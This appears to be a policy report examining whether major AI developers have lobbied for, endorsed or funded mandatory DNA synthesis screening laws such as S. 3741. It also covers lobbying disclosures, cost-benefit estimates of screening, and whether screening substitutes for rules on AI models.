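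The same reasoning easily applies to biology. A model can supply instructions, but the harm requires physical material, so a check on the material protects people whichever model wrote the instructions. Meta doesn't make this comparison, and its 48-page document doesn't mention DNA synthesis, screening or the difficulty of obtaining biological material.

At least two of NTIA's questions gave Meta a chance to discuss DNA synthesis screening. NTIA asked how hostile governments or groups might use open models to create security risks, and listed public health among the examples. Meta answered with a few sentences about hackers who break into networks and steal databases. NTIA also asked what other issues or related technologies the government should consider. Meta responded by warning that restricting open models would weaken American leadership in AI.

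Meta did check whether its model Llama 2 could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and it hired outside specialists to test future models, with an emphasis on chemical and biological risks. It runs these tests before release because it can do little afterwards. Meta told NTIA that it knew of no way to regain control of published weights that a determined and capable person couldn't overcome. This limitation makes other safeguards, including DNA screening, more valuable.

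In its report on open models, NTIA independently cautioned that information about designing a weapon may not be the hardest part of making one, since somebody with the necessary expertise and equipment still has to produce the pathogen or toxin. A developer that uses this argument ought to want the law to protect that physical barrier, because the barrier makes open release safer only while it holds. Meta had not used the argument in 2024, though it was one of the better ones available, so it was not inconsistent in failing to ask for a screening mandate.

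Meta was wary of new legal duties in general. It urged the government to build agreement around voluntary commitments "rather than look to implement hard law at this time", and wanted any federal AI legislation to focus on common standards. It also reminded NTIA of earlier objections to making cloud-computing companies verify their customers. A screening law would impose a similar duty on DNA companies. A dangerous DNA order is easier to recognise than a dangerous use of rented computers, but Meta would need to explain that difference if it asked Congress to require customer checks in the DNA industry.

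Meta did help screening, probably by accident, when it recommended adequate funding for the government's work under President Biden's executive order on AI, which included the screening framework. Meta singled out the AI Safety Institute as the priority and didn't mention the part of the order about DNA.

Wang's signature in June 2026 therefore goes well beyond what Meta said in 2024. He joined in 2025 and had no part in the earlier comments. The two positions are compatible, because Wang asked for a law on DNA providers and Meta had objected to laws on AI models. Still, his signature doesn't make the mandate Meta's policy. Suleyman also runs AI at a much larger company, but Microsoft itself published support for a named bill.

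Other people who favour open models also signed. They include Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the paper from which Meta took its method of analysing marginal risk, and Aviya Skowron, listed by FAI as head of policy at EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models. Screening appeals to this group because it offers some protection against misuse without restricting what developers may release. Wang's support is personal, but this gives Meta a good reason to back a mandate as a company.

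### xAI, Amazon, Nvidia and Mistral

Nobody from xAI, Amazon, Nvidia or the French developer Mistral was on the list of 4 June. Their absence is weak evidence about what the companies think. The organisers may not have approached them, or may have approached someone who was slow to answer or needed permission to sign. Some executives avoid open letters as a rule.

Neither Microsoft's nor Google's chief executive signed the letter, but Microsoft backed S. 3741 within a day of the letter's release, and Google's AI division backed it in July. The missing signatures are therefore not reliable evidence that either company's leaders had doubts.

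The four companies also have different interests in an American screening law. Mistral is based in France, where the European Union's proposed Biotech Act would affect the local supply of DNA more directly than anything Congress passes. Nvidia mainly sells the chips on which other companies train their models. Mistral, Nvidia and Meta all release open models, which gives them a reason to favour checks that work outside the model. These interests do not establish the companies' positions. A statement naming a bill would, and a lobbying report might if the company had also said which side it was on.

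### The Frontier Model Forum

Several developers also work together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, so Amazon takes part in the industry's joint work on biological risk even though none of its staff signed the letter. Google DeepMind consults the Forum on how to handle risky training data, such as virology datasets, according to AI News.

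The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, published on 31 July 2026, describes AI agents that could run several biological software tools in sequence, reason about the science, plan experiments, operate automated laboratories and improve a design over repeated attempts. The Forum sees large benefits for research but warns that agents may make biological capabilities easier to obtain and to use on a larger scale, including for people who intend harm.

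Microsoft had described much the same combination of technologies eight weeks earlier and had drawn a conclusion about DNA providers from it. The Forum presents the problem mainly as a challenge for AI developers, who need to understand and reduce the new risks. Its account of the danger would also support a screening law, because if an agent can handle the design and most of the laboratory work, ordering the DNA may be one of the few steps at which an outsider could still notice. The brief doesn't bind the Forum's members to any bill, but Microsoft and Google DeepMind had each separately endorsed S. 3741 before the brief appeared.

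## Did the developers lobby for the bills?

Anthropic spent about $3.5 million on lobbying in Washington in the first half of 2026 and named no DNA screening bill in either of its quarterly reports. During the same six months, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter asking Congress to mandate screening. OpenAI describes its lobbying in terms too general to show whether screening came up. Microsoft and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed S. 3741, the Cotton-Klobuchar bill, but the endorsements don't show whether their lobbyists worked on it.

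DNA companies and biosecurity groups moved much earlier. They backed S. 3741 in the week its sponsors announced it, four months before Microsoft did.

### What a lobbying report shows

The company files a quarterly lobbying report, and each outside firm it hires files its own, giving the firm's income from the company. The filer chooses issue codes from a set list, such as defence or science. Under each code, it describes the specific issues, names the lobbyists who worked on them, and lists the parts of government they contacted.

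Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, filers are supposed to list bill numbers where practicable, but companies do so unevenly. Anthropic gave the numbers of twelve bills in one quarter, while OpenAI has filed a report with none. A bill's absence from Anthropic's reports is therefore stronger evidence that the company didn't lobby on it than the same absence from OpenAI's.

Even a detailed lobbying report doesn't show how much effort went into a bill. In its second-quarter report, Anthropic listed the same long set of topics under both computing and science, with the same seven lobbyists and five parts of government. The report doesn't show which lobbyist raised which bill, with whom, or how much Anthropic spent on each.

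Filers don't state their positions, so claims about a company's aims need other evidence. The Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises corporate influence on government, writes that OpenAI spent $1.02 million in the first quarter of 2026 on lobbying Congress "to stymie regulation". A spending total can't support that claim, though it may be a fair judgement of OpenAI's conduct.

A bill can stay on a lobbying report after it has lapsed. A filer unconnected with the main developers' own reports listed the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, a 2023 bill that had died more than a year earlier, in a *Lobbying Report* (2026) published by the U.S. Senate. The filer probably copied the entry from an older report. A bill's number on a report is therefore only moderately good evidence of recent lobbying, though the example shows that filers can name a biosecurity bill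 when they want to.

Some lobbying doesn't appear in a company's own reports. The form covers the work of lobbyists, and Amodei isn't among those Anthropic lists, so a conversation between him and a senator about S. 3741 might not appear. Trade associations file separately. Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, found that two technology associations spent money on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026: TechNet spent $440,000 and NetChoice spent $60,000.

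### Anthropic's reports

According to the U.S. Senate, S. 3741 was introduced on 29 January 2026, so Anthropic had two months to lobby on it before the first quarter ended. In its report for that quarter, Anthropic (2026) disclosed $1.56 million in lobbying spending and listed bills on children's online safety, export controls and the future of the economy. It did not list S. 3741 or H.R. 3029, the voluntary standards bill, and included no entry on gene synthesis or biosecurity.

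The second quarter is a better test because it includes the June letter. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June, signed on 20 July, lists many more bills, but again includes none on screening and no general entry on biosecurity.

The table compares these two reports with OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the previous quarter. The last column gives each report's entry most closely related to DNA screening.

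| Company and quarter | Spending | Bills named | Closest general wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October to December 2025 | $890,000 | None | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Anthropic, January to March 2026 | $1.56 million | KIDS Act (H.R. 7757); AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875); Economy of the Future Commission Act (S. 4046); defence and budget legislation | "Artificial Intelligence and National Security" |
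| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | $1.97 million | Twelve bills by number, mostly on export controls, military AI, jobs and children's safety; an AI national security bill without a number; defence and budget legislation | "Artificial Intelligence, Reliability, Cybersecurity, Infrastructure and National Security" |

Anthropic would probably have named S. 3741 if the bill had been a priority, because the company usually lists specific bills and issues. Its second-quarter list includes bills on workforce transparency and on measuring how AI affects jobs, and its first-quarter report even lists the Census Bureau's budget. Its lobbyists could still have discussed DNA orders under the heading of national security.

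In those months, Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, one of its customers. Its first-quarter lobbying topics included military procurement, supply chain risk and its "acceptable use policy", which were central to the dispute, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic may reasonably have given the dispute priority over a law on DNA companies.

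That explanation is weaker for the second quarter. Anthropic still reported the procurement issues, but it also had the money and staff to lobby on many more bills. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) calculated that it spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It outspent OpenAI again and trailed only the largest technology companies.

Anthropic's lobbyists also met officials at the Commerce Department, which would write the rules under S. 3741. But Commerce also runs export controls, one of Anthropic's main lobbying subjects, and the company lists a Commerce rule on AI chip exports in both reports, so the meetings are not evidence that they discussed the bill.

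Export controls were a priority for Anthropic well before S. 3741 was introduced. Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying, puts Anthropic's own lobbying spending at $1.01 million in the third quarter of 2025 and lists the same chip rule among the company's key areas. Spending nearly doubled over the next three quarters, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have added DNA screening to its lobbying agenda, at least not as a named subject.

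Anthropic's outside firms could still have worked on screening. Four firms have represented the company, and in a separate count Legis1 attributes to them $1.02 million of its $4.94 million in lobbying since March 2023. Congress.wiki summarises the work of one, Aquia Group, as AI infrastructure, export controls, procurement standards and a bill called the GAIN AI Act. That summary covers only the main topics, so it may omit a screening bill, and the other three firms' reports might name one. The two in-house reports show only that Anthropic's own lobbying team did not report working on a screening bill between January and June 2026.

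### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI's lobbying report for the last quarter of 2025 can't show whether the company lobbied on S. 3741, because OpenAI signed the report nine days before the senators introduced the bill. H.R. 3029 was already before the House, but OpenAI didn't name that bill or any other. It described all of its lobbying in five terms: artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright, and privacy.

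The next quarter's topics were much the same. According to Axios, OpenAI reported talking to lawmakers about AI and copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure. These headings don't show whether OpenAI lobbied on S. 3741. By the second quarter, OpenAI's spending had reached $1.2 million, according to Issue One.

During an earlier Congress, one set of outside lobbyists for OpenAI gave more detail in their reports. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four bills from those reports, on AI research, AI risk management, accountability and deceptive AI in elections. The list doesn't include the Securing Gene Synthesis Act or its voluntary counterpart, S. 2356, though both were before the same Congress.

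This is better evidence than OpenAI's own reports because these lobbyists named bills. It still covers only one engagement, and the four bills were natural priorities because they would have regulated or funded OpenAI's industry. One of them, on election deepfakes, came from Senator Klobuchar, who later co-sponsored S. 3741, so OpenAI's representatives were already following her work on AI.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

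It is still unclear whether Google, Microsoft or Meta reported lobbying on DNA screening. Axios's summary of their first-quarter reports lists privacy, encryption and data flows for Meta, and children's online safety, copyright, chips and workforce training for both Meta and Google. These companies lobby on dozens of issues and the summary covers only the main ones, so the full reports may include DNA screening.

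The first quarter is also too early to be a good test for Google and Microsoft. Microsoft announced its support for S. 3741 on 4 June, so its second-quarter report covers less than four weeks after the announcement. Google DeepMind announced its support on 16 July, so Google's third-quarter report is the first to cover the period after that endorsement.

Third-quarter reports matter for the other developers too, because between July and September the House passed H.R. 3029, a member introduced H.R. 10197, and OpenAI made its endorsements. A company that decided to lobby for screening because of the June letter may not have started until July. Anthropic's reports for the first half of the year would not show lobbying that began then.

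All of these companies could afford to lobby on such a bill. According to Issue One, Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $5.3 million on lobbying in the second quarter, and Microsoft spent about $3 million. These figures don't show whether either company lobbied on S. 3741, but a few meetings with members of the Senate commerce committee, which has the bill, would cost very little by comparison.

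### Who supported S. 3741 first

The sponsors announced S. 3741 on 4 February 2026, six days after its formal introduction, which is why several accounts date the bill to February. Their press release, the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), lists six endorsers:

- Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, which make synthetic DNA
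- Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company
- Aclid, which sells screening services
- the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a research organisation
- the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to advise it

No AI developer is on the list, so none had joined the public launch, but that doesn't mean any refused to. The sponsors may have approached only companies the bill would regulate and organisations that specialise in biology. They presented the bill as a biotechnology measure and didn't mention AI in the announcement.

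The bill was still clearly connected with AI. Rocco's *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) endorsed the bill on its introduction as a response to AI making dangerous sequences easier to design and obtain. Reuters' *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026) also reported lawmakers' concerns about AI-designed genes, and described the bill's sponsors, Cotton and Klobuchar, as the third-ranking members of their parties in the Senate.

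The table compares the dates on which organisations took public positions on a mandate.

| Date | Organisation | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July 2023 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Welcomed the Securing Gene Synthesis Act on the day of its introduction |
| 4 February 2026 | Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies, Ginkgo, Aclid and two other organisations | Endorsed S. 3741 |
| 5 February 2026 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Welcomed S. 3741 and called for its enactment |
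| 6 February 2026 | Federation of American Scientists | Welcomed S. 3741 |
| 4 June 2026 | Microsoft | Supported S. 3741 |
| 16 July 2026 | Google DeepMind | Supported S. 3741 |
| 9 September 2026 | OpenAI | Endorsed California's AB 1864 |

An organisation that supports a bill at its launch has usually had a chance to discuss the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) prepared for this bill in advance. Its advocacy sheet, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), is labelled "v3.3" and dated 28 January, the day before the bill was introduced. The sheet's title has 2025 where the bill's official title has 2026, so ARI was probably working from a draft written the previous year.

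The biotechnology commission influenced the bill even earlier. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the bill partly to the commission's recommendation for broad reform of biosecurity oversight. The commission's endorsement is therefore more support for its own proposal than a fresh judgement on the bill.

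The DNA companies had a commercial reason to support the bill early. When the Securing Gene Synthesis Act appeared in 2023, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, pointed out that responsible companies were already paying for checks that less careful competitors avoided. In ARI's sheet, Twist's chief executive, Emily Leproust, describes most DNA companies as "good actors" but warns that some are not.

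Inglesby made much the same argument for S. 3741 in a February 2026 statement, describing the bill's standards as practical and already common among leading American biotechnology companies (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2026).

AI developers had no such commercial reason, which may explain why they were slower. But nothing about the bill required them to wait for the June letter.

Microsoft and Google DeepMind supported S. 3741 later than the DNA companies did, but the bill hadn't yet had a committee vote, so their support could still help persuade senators to take it up or change it.

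Developers also very likely knew about S. 3741 soon after the June letter, since Fortune (2026) mentioned the bill in its report on the letter within two days. A developer whose chief executive had just asked Congress for a mandate could have endorsed the bill at once, as Microsoft did, or explained what it wanted changed.

### OpenAI's three biology bills

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI endorsed three federal bills on biology: the Scale Biology Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act. CINA Radio's *OpenAI Backs Bills In US Congress On AI, Biological Weapon Threats* (2026), a repost of an NDTV report, attributes the endorsement to a company spokesperson. Politico reported it first.

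The bills' titles suggest that OpenAI had not backed a federal screening law, though the headline could give that impression. The Web of Biological Data Act appears to be about connecting biological datasets, and the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act about making such data suitable for AI. The Scale Biology Act's title is less clear. All three could aid biodefence, for example by giving researchers better data for designing vaccines or recognising a new pathogen, without requiring DNA companies to screen orders.

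Google DeepMind had supported the same three bills two months earlier. It supported two of them as ways to prevent misuse, so those two may contain some safeguards. But it asked separately for mandatory screening through S. 3741, which suggests it didn't expect the other bills to require screening.

OpenAI endorsed three of the five bills that Google DeepMind listed. Its reported endorsements don't include the other two, S. 3741 and America's Living Library Act. They also don't include H.R. 10197, the House screening bill, which was only fifteen days old.

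OpenAI may have endorsed S. 3741 on another occasion or still have been studying it, so news reports of three endorsements don't prove that it declined to support the bill. It had endorsed California's mandate six days before, so it clearly had no objection in principle to legal requirements for DNA providers. But the California law lets companies declare their own compliance, and it would be useful to know what OpenAI thinks of a federal bill with audits and test orders.

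OpenAI also has a business interest in better biological data, because larger, cleaner datasets could make models for life-science research, such as its GPT-Rosalind, more useful. Its support for the data bills is therefore weaker evidence of concern about biological weapons than support for a screening mandate would be, since a mandate gives OpenAI no obvious commercial benefit. This interest is no reason to doubt that the data bills are worthwhile.

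### Lobbying outside Congress

Federal lobbying reports don't cover work on state bills, so they can't show who lobbied on AB 1864. California's committee analyses are a better source because they list organisations that register support or opposition while a bill is moving. OpenAI announced its endorsement too late to influence those committees. It is not established whether Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta registered a position earlier, and their apparent silence shouldn't count against them. Any opposition was ineffective in the Assembly, where nobody voted against the final text.

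Biosecurity researchers had been active in California for years. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins testified for an earlier screening bill there in 2022, four years before OpenAI endorsed AB 1864.

The federal reports cover contacts with the White House, where officials were preparing the replacement for the 2024 screening framework. Anthropic's lobbyists reported contacting the White House Office in both quarters. They named the chip export rule as an executive action they had worked on but didn't name the screening framework, although its replacement was already months overdue. They also didn't list the White House science office, which was responsible for the replacement.

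It remains unclear whether any of the developers responded to the policy when it came out in November, or to European and British consultations on screening. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would be a particularly good test of whether developers will lobby for screening, because they could still ask legislators to strengthen it before the vote.

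## Who would pay, and have the developers offered or sought money?

DNA providers would pay for most of the checking under a mandate, while the government would pay for standards, tests and enforcement. Congress has proposed very little money for the government's share. H.R. 3029, the standards bill, would let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spend $5 million a year on screening, but it wouldn't require anyone to screen. S. 3741, the mandate that Microsoft and Google DeepMind support, authorizes no money.

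OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not ask for money for DNA screening in their March 2025 AI Action Plan submissions, although Anthropic asked for money to enforce chip controls. OpenAI has reportedly invested in two biodefence companies, which is different from paying for screening.

### Three separate costs

Providers pay for screening software and reviews of flagged orders, and they lose sales. AEI published a paper on compliance costs with two co-authors from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Nearly all the providers and scientists interviewed for it said the biggest cost came from not knowing how much screening is enough. Providers worry about spending more than their competitors, and scientists spend time finding out which documents will release a flagged order. Clear standards would therefore save providers some money.

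The November 2026 federal policy requires NIST to write those standards, but only as far as funding allows. A funding shortage would also delay suppliers' qualification, because a supplier qualifies only if it uses a screener that NIST has verified.

Enforcement also costs money, because somebody has to audit providers, place test orders, investigate failures and take offenders to court. California's law is cheap to run partly because it lets companies declare their own compliance without anyone checking, which avoids most of these costs.

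### What Congress has authorized

As introduced, H.R. 3029 authorized $5 million for each fiscal year from 2026 to 2030, according to the committee copy (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The version the House passed in July 2026, printed in the Congressional Record, authorizes the same annual amount for fiscal years 2027 to 2031, for a total of $25 million.

The $5 million would come out of funds already authorized for NIST's laboratories, so screening research would compete with their other work for funding unless Congress also gave the laboratories more. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The bill was waiting in a Senate committee when fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

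S. 3741 would give Commerce and NIST many more duties, including audits, test orders and research on better screening. The text published by the U.S. Senate authorizes no money for this work. It also gives them no power to charge providers fees, as the Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023 would have given the health department.

Commerce and NIST could still use their general budgets, and Congress could add money in a spending bill. S. 3741 requires the White House science office to identify gaps in funding for biosecurity tools within 90 days and report to Congress within another 90. Legislators might learn of a shortfall before the screening rules are due one year after enactment. But a mandate that depends on audits needs auditors from its first day, so the sponsors should have specified an amount to pay them.

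H.R. 10197 may authorize money, but Policy Soup's entry gives only the bill's title and progress. NTI wants the combined bill to authorize NIST to test screeners, but that would not necessarily fund the testing.

### What a mandate would cost and save

The most detailed estimate is in RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), which compares voluntary guidance, a condition on EU research funding, and a mandate like the one in the proposed Biotech Act. The table gives its average annual estimates over ten years, in millions of euros.

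| | Voluntary guidance | Funding condition | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government administration and enforcement | 11 | 16 | 19 |
| Screening by providers | 8 | 37 | 270 |
| Compliance by researchers | 17 | 34 | 69 |
| Research delayed, abandoned or moved abroad | 1 | 51 | 310 |
| Total cost | 38 | 140 | 660 |
| Benefit from accidents and attacks avoided | 180 | 920 | 4,100 |
| Net benefit | 140 | 780 | 3,500 |
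| Share of attacks stopped | 1% | 6% | 35% |

RAND's summary gives a higher net benefit for the mandate, €4.6 billion a year, but the detailed results show that figure is for 2036 alone. Either way, the ratio is roughly €6 of benefit for each euro spent.

On RAND's averages, moving from a funding condition to a mandate would cost another €520 million a year and bring about €3.2 billion in extra benefits, so the mandate is worth its higher cost if the estimates are roughly right. That comparison is a better guide than the benefit per euro, which is slightly higher, at about €7, for a funding condition like the American approach of November 2026.

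Government spending makes up less than 3% of the mandate's total cost. The European figure covers 27 countries, each with its own enforcement bodies, so we can't use it to predict an American budget. But it does suggest that spending less on NIST would be a poor way to save money, because providers and researchers would be spending far more on checks whose quality nobody had tested.

Scientists would bear the largest cost. RAND expects legal penalties to make providers more cautious, so that they refuse more legitimate orders. It also expects a mandate to reduce orders placed in the EU by 0.6%, because of higher prices, research leaving the EU and the "chilling effect" of regulation. It values each order refused or not placed at €1,000, with a range from €100 to €3,100.

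### How far to trust the estimates

The benefits depend mostly on preventing rare disasters. RAND assumes a 1% chance in 2027 of a biological event about as harmful as COVID-19, based on a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts put the annual risk at 1.5%. It also estimates how likely the event is to start in the EU with a synthesis order, and how likely screening is to prevent it. The mandate would stop paying for itself in 2036 if the chance of such an event in 2027 were below 0.06%.

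That leaves a wide margin for error, but expert forecasts of events this rare are hard to check. RAND ran the model 1,000 times with different values for more than 200 uncertain inputs. Its 90% range for the mandate's average annual net benefit extends from a loss of €400 million to a gain of €14 billion, and about 7% of the runs across its scenarios showed a loss.

Preventing accidents accounts for more than two-fifths of the mandate's estimated benefits, which means that much of the case for a mandate doesn't depend on attackers, whether or not they use AI. RAND assumes that screening would prevent almost all accidents in laboratories that aren't approved to handle dangerous pathogens, because those laboratories could no longer order the material. This assumption is optimistic, since some would still find a foreign supplier or get the material from a colleague.

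The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a similar study in December 2025. According to AEI, the study found that a British mandate covering sequences over 50 base pairs would yield roughly £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. AEI expects similar results in the United States because few of the assumptions are specific to Britain and larger American companies could spread their fixed costs over more orders.

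The British and European estimates are not independent. RAND adapted the British model for the European study, which the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio commissioned. Richard Bruns co-wrote the RAND study and worked on the British study's annexes. Twist Bioscience lists those annexes among its publications. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than two separate models would provide, though none of this makes the results wrong.

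The study did not persuade the British government to change course. Vallance, a minister, confirmed in a written answer to Parliament (*Genetics*, 2026) that the think tank presented its findings to the science department in January. Asked for the government's assessment of the study, Vallance neither accepted nor disputed the estimate, and said the department was still monitoring its voluntary guidance.

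### What reviews would cost a small provider

RAND assumes that reviewing a flagged order costs €100 and that providers will flag between 0.5% and 4% of orders. It calls €100 conservative, since some companies report paying $20 to check a customer. This example uses a hypothetical small provider that fills 10,000 orders a year at an average price of €200, for €2 million in revenue. The last row treats $20 as €20.

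| | 0.5% of orders flagged | 4% of orders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to review | 50 | 400 |
| Annual cost at €100 each | €5,000 (0.25% of revenue) | €40,000 (2% of revenue) |
| Annual cost at €20 each | €1,000 (0.05% of revenue) | €8,000 (0.4% of revenue) |

Refused orders would add little to the cost. RAND expects providers to release 95% to 99% of flagged orders after review, so this company would refuse at most 20 orders a year, worth €4,000 in total.

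The price of the product matters more. If the average order cost €50 instead of €200, the same 400 reviews would take 8% of revenue, because an expert needs as long to review a cheap order as an expensive one. This is why ARI warned in 2025 that falling DNA prices make screening a growing share of providers' costs. But according to AEI, screening is a relatively small part of operating costs for small companies that sell long or difficult sequences, and many of them already know their customers well from working with them on each design.

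A small provider also has fixed costs. If it needed a part-time compliance officer at an assumed €40,000 a year, that would cost a further 2% of revenue in the €200 case. A company with a hundred times the sales would need more compliance staff, but probably not a hundred times as many.

The example leaves out software, recordkeeping and customers' own paperwork. RAND estimates that private costs total about 20% of what customers spend on synthetic DNA and RNA. That would be a lot for a provider to absorb, but synthetic DNA is usually less than 1% of a research budget, so passing the whole cost on to customers would raise research spending by at most 0.2%. A provider can pass it on more easily if its competitors have to screen too.

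Governments could also reduce screening costs without subsidies. AEI suggests giving approved screening companies secure access to the federal list of institutions registered to work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, so that known researchers can be cleared quickly. S. 3741 offers providers technical help but no money.

### Have developers asked for public money?

In July 2025, ARI asked the White House to find dedicated money for screening in NIST's existing budget, so that work could start before Congress acted. It also asked the administration to seek appropriations from Congress for a database of sequences of concern and for a contractor to run a system that detects split orders. To encourage better software, it suggested prizes and advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to buy a product if someone develops it.

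The developers' main policy documents contain nothing comparable on DNA. The three Action Plan submissions don't mention screening. The June 2026 letter asks for a legal duty but not for money to enforce it. Meta's 2024 request for adequate funding of President Biden's AI order covered the screening framework only incidentally.

Developers ask for public money when they consider it important. In 2025, Anthropic argued that chip export controls need a well-funded Commerce Department. That argument applies almost word for word to S. 3741, which would put the same department in charge of DNA screening. In its June 2026 biodefence plan, OpenAI asked governments to pay for testing facilities, but not for screening.

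It is unclear whether any developer has asked for NIST screening funds or for subsidies to small providers. One may have done so in a letter to the appropriations committees or a private meeting, for example. Microsoft and Google DeepMind have the most obvious reason to ask, because they support a bill that needs the money but doesn't authorize it.

### The developers' own money

OpenAI has reportedly invested in two biodefence start-ups, Red Queen Bio and Valthos. These are investments rather than gifts, since OpenAI would own a share of each company and could profit. They are consistent with its June 2025 prediction that AI and biosecurity would produce attractive new companies. Biodefence also includes vaccines, treatments and outbreak detection, so an investment in a biodefence company supports screening only if the company works on screening.

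OpenAI's sponsored access for Fourth Eon Biosecurity is more relevant because Fourth Eon builds software that checks DNA orders, but OpenAI offered free use of a model, not a cash grant. Researchers developing new screening methods told AEI that uncertainty about future legal requirements makes it harder to raise money and find business partners. A federal mandate might therefore bring a company like Fourth Eon customers and help it more than free access to a model.

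Grants by the OpenAI Foundation should be counted separately from the company's investments, because a grant brings no share of the recipient's profits. Two of the foundation's senior staff signed the June letter, but it is not established whether the foundation has paid for screening work. It is also not established whether Anthropic, Google or Microsoft have donated to screening tools or to groups that campaign for a mandate. Political donations would be relevant only if the recipient worked on screening, because many groups that campaign on AI policy have other priorities.

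The sums are small for these companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $5.3 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, slightly more than H.R. 3029 would give NIST for screening in a year. Developers could pay to maintain free screening tools such as the Common Mechanism and SecureDNA, or fund expert reviewers for small providers to share. Paying for NIST's tests would be harder to justify, because the agency needs to be independent of the companies whose technology it evaluates, and some AI developers now make their own screening technology.

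## Do the developers support screening as well as rules on AI models, or instead of them?

Anthropic asked for binding rules on AI models in 2023, well before its chief executive signed a letter calling for mandatory DNA screening. OpenAI opposed a major California AI safety bill in 2024, but by September 2026 it was asking for both rules on AI models and screening in the same post. Google DeepMind also asked for both in July 2026. There is less evidence about Microsoft and Meta. None of the five is known to have cited DNA screening as a reason to leave AI models unregulated, though a company could have done so privately.

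### Why the support looks convenient

A screening mandate would cost an AI developer almost nothing, because DNA companies and their customers would pay for it. A developer that supports one can tell legislators that it favours regulation. The mandate may help the developer even more by reducing the pressure to control its models, since a model that explains how to make a virus seems less alarming if a DNA provider will stop the dangerous order. No company has to make this argument for it to have an effect, because members of Congress who have passed a popular bill on AI and biological weapons may feel that they have dealt with the problem.

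The timing of the June 2026 letter could add to the suspicion that developers support screening instead of rules on AI models. FAI posted the letter, in which leaders of AI developers asked Congress to regulate DNA companies, on 4 June. The same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check every six months that they were following the plans. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. However, the signatories had signed the letter before the draft came out, so it was probably not a response to the draft.

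The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. A state law on DNA companies would presumably have survived, because it doesn't regulate AI development. A developer could therefore praise California's screening law while helping Congress override California's AI safety law. If developers are using screening as a substitute for rules on AI models, their records should show something like this combination.

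### What the letter's defenders say

A federal advisory board recommended common mandatory screening standards in the 2000s, when the concern was that someone could order smallpox DNA by mail. AI developers later joined a campaign that biosecurity experts had started, so it is unlikely that they invented the idea to protect themselves.

The companies that would have to obey the law also want it. Gammack, the head of Ansa Biotechnologies, writes that "companies do not usually ask the government to regulate them" but that DNA providers do. Josh Wentzel of FAI, which co-organised the letter, made the same point to Quiroz-Gutierrez, calling a mandate "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". He hoped that Congress would pass the Cotton-Klobuchar bill once it saw the AI and DNA industries agree. Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, considers screening one of the most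 actionable steps available and believes it preserves innovation.

Wentzel's description is a good reason to pass the bill, but it also helps explain the worry that Congress will require screening instead of regulating AI models. Legislators tend to prefer measures that nobody opposes. Rules on AI models have powerful opponents, so Congress could easily pass a screening law without passing those rules.

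The best reply is that American law can't control some models. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants federal safety rules to apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", and doesn't want them to become a disguised policy on open models. He also expects open models to approach the capability of today's most advanced systems and become widely available. Under such rules, someone could still get help from a capable open model, and a DNA provider might be the only company able to stop them. Even a much stricter American law would not remove models that people abroad have already copied.

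At least one of the letter's organisers supports both kinds of law. In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower successor to their draft. Trahan's *What They're Saying* quotes Samuel Hammond, FAI's chief economist, praising the bill's independent audits and its focus on a few companies. It quotes no AI developers.

### What critics say

Direct criticism of the letter is hard to find, and none seems to come from a prominent critic. That may be because screening is popular, or because critics of the AI companies were focused on larger issues. These critics mostly object to the developers' wider calls for regulation, but some of their objections also apply to the letter.

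Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, accuses the industry of inconsistency. "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails," he wrote in the *Guardian*, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. He noted that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws. His complaint would also apply to a company that supported rules for DNA providers while resisting rules for itself.

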